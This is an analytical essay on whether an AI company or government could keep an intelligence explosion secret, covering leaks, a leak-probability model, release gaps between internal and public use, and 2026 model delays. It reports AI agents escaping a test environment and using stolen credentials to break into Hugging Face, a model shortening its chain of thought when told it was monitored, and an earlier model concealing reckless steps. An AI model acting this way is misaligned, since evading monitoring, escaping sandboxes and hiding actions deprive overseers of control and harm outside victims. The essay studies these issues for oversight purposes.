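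A government could hide an AI project inside an existing company without producing the signs that would expose one built from nothing, because the data centres, staff and trained models already exist. Officials could classify part of the company's research and leave its chatbot on sale, and satellite images would show the same buildings using the same amount of power. The scenario *AI 2027* also gives officials a role inside a company project of this kind. The United States has legal tools that might help, including the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry to put national defence first, and a 1951 law that lets the government keep patent applications secret.

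Taking over AI development would cost the government much more than buying the models. The public would have to replace any money from customers and investors that a closed project lost. Congress has hesitated over $1.2 billion for Genesis. Many researchers are foreign citizens who might not get security clearance, and others might refuse to work for the military. The government has less reason to take these risks while it can get the models under contract.

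A government AI project big enough to win the race would be too big to hide from a rival that was looking for it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project for AI would alarm China, which could respond by sabotaging the project's data centres.

Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and a crisis could change politicians' minds quickly, as he expects. But up to December 2026, the American government had mostly acted as a customer and promoter of AI companies. If that changed, a closed state project would most likely be set up inside a well-known company.

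## Leaks, theft and the number of people who know

A secret project inside a well-known company would depend on the staff keeping quiet. A good deal of information has leaked from AI companies since 2022, through carelessness, theft and employees who talked. Most of the cases on record revealed a new system or how a company had built one, and none exposed a previously unknown AI developer.

### Systems that outsiders heard about early

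In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two unnamed people who said several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal, warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. After Reuters asked about the letter, OpenAI acknowledged a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") in an email to staff, according to Fortune (2023). Some employees thought Q* might be a breakthrough, and it could reportedly do well on basic mathematics tests.

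The public learned the project's name and a hint of what it could do from the leak. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company had taken a big step towards superintelligence or had a program that was good at arithmetic. In late 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, and press reports have linked that model to Q*. If those reports are right, the leak was accurate about the project, but the alarm was at least premature.

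Outsiders learned far more about Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported on 26 March that the company had left a draft announcement of the model where anyone could search for it, among nearly 3,000 other unpublished files. In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed", said it was well ahead of every other model at hacking, and described a plan for a limited release. Anthropic blamed human error for the leak and confirmed that a few customers were already testing the model. It announced the limited release in April, so the leak brought the news forward by a few weeks at most.

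On the day of that announcement, a handful of people from a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission. They were still using it two weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Anthropic was investigating whether they had gained access through an outside supplier, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users* (2026). The group reportedly didn't use the model for hacking. In a limited release, the staff and suppliers of every chosen organisation can also give outsiders access to the model, and the developer can't supervise most of them.

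### Weights, code and designs

Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. By early March 2023, somebody had posted a link to a copy on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. The leak gave people the model itself but revealed little about how Meta trained it, because Meta had already published a paper on that.

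A hacker stole information about OpenAI's designs at around the same time. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a republished New York Times report, says the hacker read an internal forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023. They didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and no customer data had been stolen. The public found out in July 2024. Fortune (2024) also covered the intrusion, and the memo that Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote to the board afterwards about the risk that foreign governments would steal the company's secrets.

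Between May 2022 and April 2023, Google engineer Linwei Ding stole more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software in the company's AI supercomputers. He was also setting up a company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, almost two years after the thefts began. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. It was the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

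In 2026, a few days after the Mythos mistake, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its popular tool for programmers (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). That October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI found the recorder about two days after he had allegedly planted it. The company had no sign that he had taken weights or source code, according to CNA's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested by FBI for planting covert recording device*.

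The most consequential leak about a method concerned OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, shortly before the model's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. Reasoning models normally write out a chain of thought, the steps of their reasoning in something close to plain English, which researchers read to check for misbehavior. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) calls the new technique "recurrent depth". It lets the model do more of its thinking between the words it writes.

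OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Days later, the company's own system card for Astra confirmed what had worried people, that its chain of thought was substantially harder for researchers to monitor than those of earlier models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026). In one test, Astra wrote a shorter chain of thought when told somebody was monitoring it. OpenAI might have published this without the leak, but the leak started the argument before anyone could use the model.

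### What the AI was doing

Very little has leaked about how companies use AI in-house. The clearest case was caused by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online, to get information they needed for a task. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also notes that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health statistics site in June. The prime minister complained that OpenAI took far too long to inform his government.

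These events could become public without any employee talking. The agents had left the company's own computers, so victims elsewhere could notice something and demand an explanation.

### Why AI companies leak

The people who know a company's secrets often go to work for its competitors. John Schulman, who helped create ChatGPT, left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 and had moved to Thinking Machines by February 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that several Thinking Machines researchers returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A researcher who changes jobs can leave every document behind and still remember which experiments failed. California, where most of these companies are based, doesn't let employers enforce agreements that stop people from joining a rival.

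Many AI researchers share houses or meet at parties, where they can learn a lot from what a friend won't talk about. They also publish papers and post about their work, though less freely than before ChatGPT.

Companies share some secrets on purpose, in exchange for money, chips or customers. Safe Superintelligence had to show Nvidia its research to get chips. The files that Anthropic exposed in March 2026 included plans for a retreat at an English manor, where the heads of large European companies would try out unreleased Claude abilities. Those guests would have had reason to tell their own managers about what they saw.

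Other employees talk because they are worried. The Q* letter, for example, was a warning that later leaked. In 2026 Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, and 1,385 others signed a public petition asking the US government to slow the pace of AI development. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes her guess that the signatories made up 8–10% of the staff of the leading AI companies. If she was right, those companies employed roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people in total.

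### What has stayed secret

None of the cases above put the weights of a leading OpenAI, Google or Anthropic model on the internet. OpenAI has never published the number of weights in GPT-4, although it released the model in March 2023 and many of its staff have since left to work elsewhere. The compute behind the 2026 Claude models is an even better example of a secret known to many employees, since a fair number of people at Anthropic must have known the rough amount before Kaplan corrected the public estimates.

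How easily a secret reaches the public depends on the kind of information. "We have a new model and it is very good at hacking" is one sentence, and any journalist can see why it matters. A training method may take hundreds of pages to explain, and most readers wouldn't want it. Competitors do, and they can hire someone who has used it, so three companies may know a method that the public doesn't.

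Companies guard their model designs especially closely. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff from the evaluation group METR "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems. The access excluded model architectures, which Anthropic said had a high risk of leaking, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

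### How the odds change with the size of the group

A simple model shows how much depends on the number of people who know. Suppose that N people know a secret, and that each has the same probability p of leaking it in any year, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one of them leaks it within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

If p is 1% and 3,000 people know, the chance of a leak within a month is about 92%. If only 50 people know, it is about 4%. The larger group has an even chance of keeping the secret for a little over eight days, and the smaller group for about 16 months.

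The 1% is only for illustration. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate p from three real secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee study (in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated), and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He divided the risk among everyone who might have known and got yearly rates between about 4 and 250 in a million.

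These figures are deliberately low. For the surveillance programme, Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as insiders, which makes the estimated chance of any one of them leaking very low. That secret and the FBI's both lasted six years, but he counted only 500 people for the FBI's. If only 500 people at the agency had known, his method would give the same leak rate for both.

The intrusion into OpenAI's forum allows a rough estimate of p for an AI company. The staff heard about it in April 2023, and the press reported it about 15 months later. OpenAI had more than 700 employees by November 2023. If 500 people knew on average, they kept the secret for 625 person-years, which suggests a p of about 0.16%. One case isn't enough to establish p, but this estimate falls between Grimes's highest rate and the illustrative 1%.

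| Yearly chance that one person leaks | 50 people, one month | 50 people, one year | 3,000 people, one month | 3,000 people, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (illustrative) | 4% | 39% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.16% (OpenAI forum) | 0.7% | 8% | 33% | 99% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes, highest) | 0.1% | 1.2% | 6% | 52% |
| 0.0004% (Grimes, lowest) | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

At the forum rate, a company of 3,000 could well keep a secret for a month but almost certainly not for a year. An intelligence explosion as fast as Prometheus's would be over before the number of people who knew mattered much.

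The assumption that people leak independently is doubtful, because colleagues talk to each other and the same event can frighten or anger all of them at once. Suppose half of a company's secrets are so dull that nobody ever leaks them, and the other half have a p of 2%. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 3,000 people leaks a given secret within a month falls from 92% to about 50%. An average rate may therefore overstate the risk for dull secrets and understate it for shocking ones.

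A leak also has to convince people. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a leaked memo causes a public outcry, but in reality people in AI often make startling claims, and most readers discount them. A major news agency reported on Q* and OpenAI acknowledged the project, but nobody outside the company could tell how important it was. If outsiders believed only one leak in ten, 3,000 people with a p of 1% would have about a 22% chance of producing a convincing leak within a month.

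### If AI systems do most of the work

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, argues that AI could greatly reduce the number of people who know about a secret project. Its author accepts that hundreds of people at an AI company can't keep a secret for long. But in an intelligence explosion, AI systems would do most of the research, and a small group of scientists might direct thousands of them. The company could move other employees to unrelated projects to avoid a suspicious wave of departures.

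The essay compares AI workers to researchers on a secret military project in North Korea, who can't leave the site and whose bosses read everything they write. Few companies could treat people this way, and those that tried would get less work out of them. A company can control AI this way with almost no downside. It can record everything an AI system does, question it as often as it likes and erase its memory afterwards. It can also use AI to watch the remaining human staff, for example by looking for signs that someone is about to talk to a journalist.

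The arithmetic partly supports the essay. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking per year, at least one leak within six months is practically certain among 3,000 people, but the chance is 22% among 50. The author thinks an intelligence explosion might need only a few months of secrecy, and calls a secret one "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning."

But a company can't start with 50 people. Thousands of employees would have watched the AI improve, and those the company moved to other work would still remember what they saw. Grimes's original equations allowed the total risk of a leak to fall as the number of insiders fell. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this, so the total risk can only rise with time. If all 3,000 people knew for a month before the company restricted the project to 50, the company would already have run that month's 92% risk.

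The remaining 50 might also be more likely to talk, because the secret would be far more important than most. If they believed they were watching a few executives take control of the most powerful technology in history, p might be 10% instead of 1%. The chance of a leak in six months would then be 93%. But the company would choose people it trusted and pay them very well, which might keep p low.

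AI workers could expose a project too. If 10,000 agents each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of doing something that revealed it, together they would add as much risk as 100 employees who each had a 1% chance. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can act outside the company without anyone telling them to. Agents are also even less independent of one another than people are, because copies of one model share the same faults and may all misbehave together.

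There is some evidence for the essay's point about surveillance. OpenAI said it used its internal AI models to identify the person who had planted the recorder and to trace where the device came from. A company that can find a culprit this way may be able to deter others. It is less clear whether it could detect someone who memorised a few facts and repeated them to a reporter.

### Customers, spies, buildings and money

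The essay gives several reasons the plan might fail even if the staff kept quiet. One is that developers may need customers to help train their models. This seems a weak obstacle for a company with a popular chatbot, because it can still learn from users of an older model while keeping the newest one in-house. It can also train a model without customers, on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark.

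Foreign spies are more likely to find out about a secret AI project. The author argues that a government would see less reason for secrecy if China was going to discover the project anyway. Spying makes it harder to surprise a rival state, but it does little to inform the public, because spies don't publish what they find. Stalin knew about the atomic bomb before most of Congress did, and the Chinese government could likewise know about an AI project without American voters knowing.

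The data centres are already visible, and the essay points out that most of the construction would happen before the explosion began, so satellite pictures would show little change. Somebody might work out that a company had far more computers than its customers needed, but they would have to know how many people used the public models and how much compute each answer took. The company could make this harder to calculate by offering the public a smaller, cheaper model.

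A secret AI project may not need one enormous site. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a Google DeepMind method that lets developers split a training run between distant data centres while sending about a hundredth as much data between them. If methods like this work for the largest models, a company could spread its training over several ordinary sites.

Capital is the most serious of these obstacles. The essay estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost between $70 million and $2 trillion, and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as its main case. Private investors have paid for projects of that size, such as the Channel Tunnel ($21 billion in today's money) and the Gorgon gas project in Australia ($54 billion). But investors could inspect the plans for a tunnel, and everyone knew what it was for. Fortune listed the lack of products as a weakness of newer AI companies such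 as Thinking Machines, which had released only one by January 2026.

An established company would pay part of the cost with revenue from older models. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue would cover the essay's lower figure of $10 billion in under two months, though the company was spending more than it earned. It would still need outside money for the higher figure. Investors putting in tens of billions would want to know why the company needed the money, and N would grow with each bank or fund that was told the real reason.

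A commenter on the essay doubts that one company could get so far ahead, because cheap models can already do much of the work of expensive ones. The author replies that progress that looks steady inside a company could look sudden to outsiders. If a company released models at the usual intervals while its research sped up, each public model would be a bigger jump than the last.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

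An employee who wanted to reveal a secret intelligence explosion would need evidence. The essay's author expected people to dismiss a researcher's post about it as hype, but later became slightly more optimistic after a commenter suggested showing people records of the AI's work or a large amount of internal correspondence. However, companies forbid their staff to share such material, as a dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 showed.

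After the article about Astra appeared in September, OpenAI began investigating who had leaked the design. Its security team asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of passing information to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him on the encrypted app Signal. OpenAI dismissed them on 1 October, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

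All three had worked on keeping AI systems open to inspection. Balesni and Korbak had led an influential paper on monitoring the chain of thought, and Balesni had been trying to get companies to agree not to build models that hid it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help.

Each of the three described a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak was told, without details, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI's only stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She wrote that she had been given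 access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full, the company said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, but did not say what it was. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and promised to keep working with outside safety organisations. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company hadn't approved Signal for this use, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

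Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Three different explanations could mean that OpenAI was looking for a pretext, or that the three people had done different things. The company may have evidence it can't publish without revealing more of its secrets. But as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out, a company that had punished its staff for speaking up would also deny having done so, so the denial does little to reassure the people who still work there.

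A similar dispute had arisen in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and believed the company had political reasons for dismissing him. OpenAI said his warnings about security had not led to his departure. A few months before the dismissals, the company had advertised for an "insider risk investigator", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*.

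Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. In the simple model, this fear lowers p. If it halved p from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of a leak within a month would fall from 92% to 71% among 3,000 people, and from 4% to 2% among 50. Threats would not keep a secret that the whole company knew, but they could make a leak from a small group even less likely.

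Fear may also change who hears a warning. If people can lose their jobs for talking to an approved evaluator like METR, some may go to a reporter instead, because they have to give METR their names but can often stay anonymous in the press. The public might then hear more alarming fragments, like the Q* story, and get fewer careful reports like METR's on Hugging Face.

Outside evaluators could give insiders a way to raise the alarm without leaking anything, because the company would already have given the evaluators access. OpenAI ran a trial of this with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, but METR said OpenAI had removed some of the findings METR could share. Anthropic's agreement gives METR much wider access but excludes model architectures, the subject that started the dispute over Astra.

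## How long companies use models before the public can

The release gap is the time between a model's first use inside a company and its public release. Its length matters because a secret that thousands of employees know is much easier to keep for a month than for a year. Few companies publish both dates, and even when they do, it can be hard to tell which model the dates refer to.

### From the end of training to the release

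After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse dangerous requests. They save copies of the model, called snapshots, during this further training, and staff can start using an early snapshot before the training ends.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a published report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, describes the next steps in one case. Anthropic tested several snapshots, including a "helpful only" version with no safeguards, which customers never get. It gave the model to outside groups, including government bodies, to test for risks such as hacking and loss of control. Meanwhile, its own staff used the model, and Anthropic counted their reports of odd behaviour as evidence about its safety. Because in-house use is partly a test, even a company with nothing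 to hide would use a model before releasing it.

The developer also has to build safeguards for customers, such as classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous topics. It may also need to make the model cheaper to run. When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview after two months, it charged about half as much for the new models, according to *Behold Mythos!*. The price cut suggests that Anthropic had reduced its costs, though companies also cut prices to win customers.

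Outsiders seldom learn how long each step takes. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* leaves out many models because nobody disclosed how long outside testers had access to them. The list's compiler used Claude for the research and spot-checked the results.

### Why the gap is hard to measure

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. Stix and colleagues say it was available inside the company for six months before release. On the release day, Microsoft revealed that its new Bing chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks. Some members of the public had therefore already used GPT-4 without knowing it, so the gap between training and public use could be about five to seven months.

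A model's name can also refer to more than one model. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two models under that name, one in June 2024 and an improved one in October. The gap between training and release was about two to five months if he meant the June model, and six to nine if he meant the October one.

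Releasing smaller versions first causes a similar problem. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, released a smaller version, o3-mini, on 31 January 2025, and released the full o3 on 16 April. A customer who tried o3-mini in February had used a model from the o3 family, but not the one with the best results.

A model's release date can depend on where the customer lives. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* studied 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, looking at models that reached Europe late or not at all.

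Some systems have no clear release date. Stix and colleagues mention Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice and which OpenAI had finished by late 2022. They date its public availability to early 2024, but OpenAI was then only previewing it with a small group of partners. They also mention TestGen-LLM, which Meta used only in-house to write software tests for Instagram and Facebook.

The table gives the best available dates for some well-known models. "Unknown" means there is no reliable public date.

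| Model | First internal use | Announcement | Public release | Release gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | By May 2022, according to an employee | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | About 10 months |
| GPT-4 | Unknown, but training ended in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | About 5 to 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Unknown, but training took place in early 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 20 June 2024, improved version 22 October | About 2 to 9 months |
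| OpenAI o1 | Unknown | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024, as a preview | Unknown |
| OpenAI o3 | Unknown | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | At least 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Limited release only | No public release |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | By 28 September 2026 | Rollout halted on 28 September 2026 | Unknown |
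| Claude research version that proved the Riemann hypothesis | Unknown | November 2026, with the proof | None by late November 2026 | Still open |

If the Q* project that leaked in November 2023 was an early form of o1, OpenAI staff had the method about ten months before customers did, though they may not have had a finished model. The date for the first Claude comes from an employee who told a journalist that Anthropic had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022. Anthropic may have improved that model considerably before the launch.

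Of these models, only Mythos Preview has an exact date for when staff first used it. The most complete records come from companies that wanted to explain a delay, so the time between staff use and public access may have been quite different for models released without an explanation.

### Three to nine months

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, made the best-known estimate. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he runs, he guessed that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He didn't say how he arrived at these figures.

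Kokotajlo measures a different period from the release gap. It starts when a model first has the ability, which may be in the middle of training, and ends when the public hears about it, even if nobody outside the company can use the model yet. For o3, that period ended in December 2024, four months before the full model came out.

GPT-4 fits his range, and the first Claude falls just outside it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview sooner, 42 days after staff got the first version, and had already confirmed on day 30 that the model existed, because of the exposed draft. For Mythos to fit the range, its new abilities would have had to exist by about 7 January. They may have, because Anthropic saw signs of unusual strength during training, but it hasn't said when it saw them.

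Kokotajlo expected the delay to grow once a company had artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task. He thought the company's leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors speeding up and the government stepping in. They would also need to tell fewer people about the system, since the AI would do much of the research. No company had announced such a system by December 2026, so the short wait for Mythos neither confirms nor refutes this prediction.

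A company's lead over its customers can grow in ability even if it stays the same in months. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a lead of three and a half months in late 2026 was equal to about seven months of progress at the old speed.

The gap also matters more when new models come often. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every three months. If it releases each one after six weeks, its staff have a better model than the public does half the time. If it waits three and a half months, its staff always have a better model, and for about two weeks in every cycle they have two unreleased models that are each better than anything on sale.

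### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic was worried that an early version of Mythos might damage the company's own computer systems, so it spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. It had not done this with any earlier model. Mythos passed, and Anthropic made it available internally on 24 February 2026.

A forum post titled *claude mythos preview system card* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic says its staff used Mythos broadly, often with more access and less human supervision than they gave earlier models. The company says Mythos was unusually reliable, but on rare occasions took reckless steps to finish a difficult task. In a few cases, earlier versions of Mythos also seemed to conceal that they had done so.

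In tests, Anthropic found that Mythos could discover and exploit zero-day flaws (ones the software's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Finding such flaws is useful both for repairing software and for breaking into it, so Anthropic decided to give access first to people who would repair them.

On 7 April Anthropic announced a limited release called Project Glasswing. Some organisations that maintain important software could use Mythos, but only for cybersecurity. Anthropic said its safety policy hadn't required it to withhold the model from everyone else. The commentary *Claude Mythos* calls Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from all public use, though a small version of GPT-2 was public from the start.

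The partners seem to have made good use of their head start. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson finds that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. He can't tell from the count how many Mythos found, and other AI models were getting better at this work too. But if the plan worked, one would expect a jump of that size soon after the partners got the model.

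The public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff had first used Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the release explains that Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to trusted partners. Fable 5 had classifiers that looked for dangerous requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. When a classifier detected one, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead. Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Mythos 5 did far better.

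So the public gained access to most of what the model could do, but safeguards still blocked its use for hacking. Anthropic's testers concluded that these safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. A customer who got past them would have had roughly the hacking ability that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release in April.

### What Anthropic hid, and for how long

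Anthropic never hid the project's existence, which is one of the five things a developer can hide. The company was famous, and it was public knowledge that it was training new models.

Anthropic hid this model for 30 days, until the draft leaked. In February it published a report on the risks of its models, but the most capable one it discussed was Claude Opus 4.6.

The model's abilities stayed mostly hidden for another 12 days, until Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages. That is much longer than what most companies write about products they sell. Outsiders still had to trust Anthropic on most of the results, but the partners and outside testers could check some of them.

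How Anthropic made Mythos is still largely secret. The company described the training data as a proprietary mix of material from the internet, other datasets and text written by AI models, a description that fits many models. It attributed the unusually large improvement to human research rather than AI, but said it couldn't publish the details. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes the company's admission that this was its most direct evidence and also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

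The public also learned only part of what staff did with Mythos. The most important use for the question of secret AI projects would be AI research. During the first weeks, employees claimed several times that Mythos had made a major research contribution by itself, but Anthropic investigated and found that these claims didn't hold up. If that is right, the company gained little from the six weeks in which outsiders couldn't use the model, at least in the work that could have put it permanently ahead. However, Anthropic said it was less confident than for any earlier model that AI wasn't dramatically speeding up its research.

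Anthropic kept Mythos secret for a short time, then restricted access to it for a longer period. In *Life 3.0*, the Omegas hide what Prometheus can do because they want to use it against everyone else's wishes. Anthropic, however, disclosed its model's most alarming ability to explain why it wasn't releasing the model to the public.

### The pause of November 2026

In October 2026, Amodei wrote that by holding Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," according to *Same Song, New Ticker*.

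On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further delays. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for laws to slow the development of the most capable AI and listed what Anthropic was already doing. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improved. Anthropic had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it did more testing and strengthened its monitoring.

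Holding a model back from customers lengthens the release gap, and Amodei gave no end date for that, but holding it back from staff shortens the gap because internal use starts later. A model that almost no one can use for two months is less worrying than one that a company uses for research during those two months without its customers knowing the model exists.

Amodei also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the delay an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

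If Anthropic had been required to wait 14 days after staff got Mythos before using it for such research, it would still have had 28 days to do so before the announcement. A 60-day wait would have lasted until late April, so the public would have known about Mythos before Anthropic could use it to help build a successor. A long enough wait would therefore make it harder to use a secret model for an intelligence explosion, even without a disclosure rule.

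In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated how much such waits would delay AI progress. Its median forecast is that a 14-day wait for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's other measure, postponing pretraining of its next model by six weeks, would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because it happens once and the company's researchers keep working in the meantime. All these figures come from a model of AI progress with very wide margins of error.

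Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic keeps to its rules. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides which research counts as safety and which as capabilities, when much of the work could count as either. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person wonders whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replies that somebody would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. METR and the other evaluators now working inside Anthropic are better placed than the public to notice.

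OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### Reasons to release less

Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that companies would release less as their models got better, for commercial reasons. A model able to do AI research would replace an AI company's scarcest and most expensive workers, and a company with a few hundred researchers might suddenly have the equivalent of tens of millions. The income from selling access could seem small compared with the value of getting to AGI sooner.

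The other reason is competition. Competitors can study and copy any public model, and use it in their own research. If the first company to reach AGI wins most of the market, a company might stop releasing its best models, and stop talking about them, until it had one that nobody could match.

By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, who said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

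The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is hard to check. But unreleased models were responsible for both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the attack on Hugging Face.

But the employees' reason differed from those in the Apollo report. They feared that nobody could control the models, and some feared that executives would release them anyway for the money. In the documented delays of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also cited safety. Safety could be a respectable excuse for a commercial decision, but Anthropic lost part of its lead, which makes that less likely for Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

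The short time that models stay ahead of competitors is also good commercial evidence against a general retreat from public release. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capability index for about a year after its release, and no model since has led for as long. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A company that kept a model to itself for a year would probably struggle to sell it afterwards, because customers could get an equally good one for little more than the cost of running it.

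Anthropic kept selling new models even as it called for a slowdown. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's value at about $1.3 trillion after the initial excitement. That valuation depends on expected sales.

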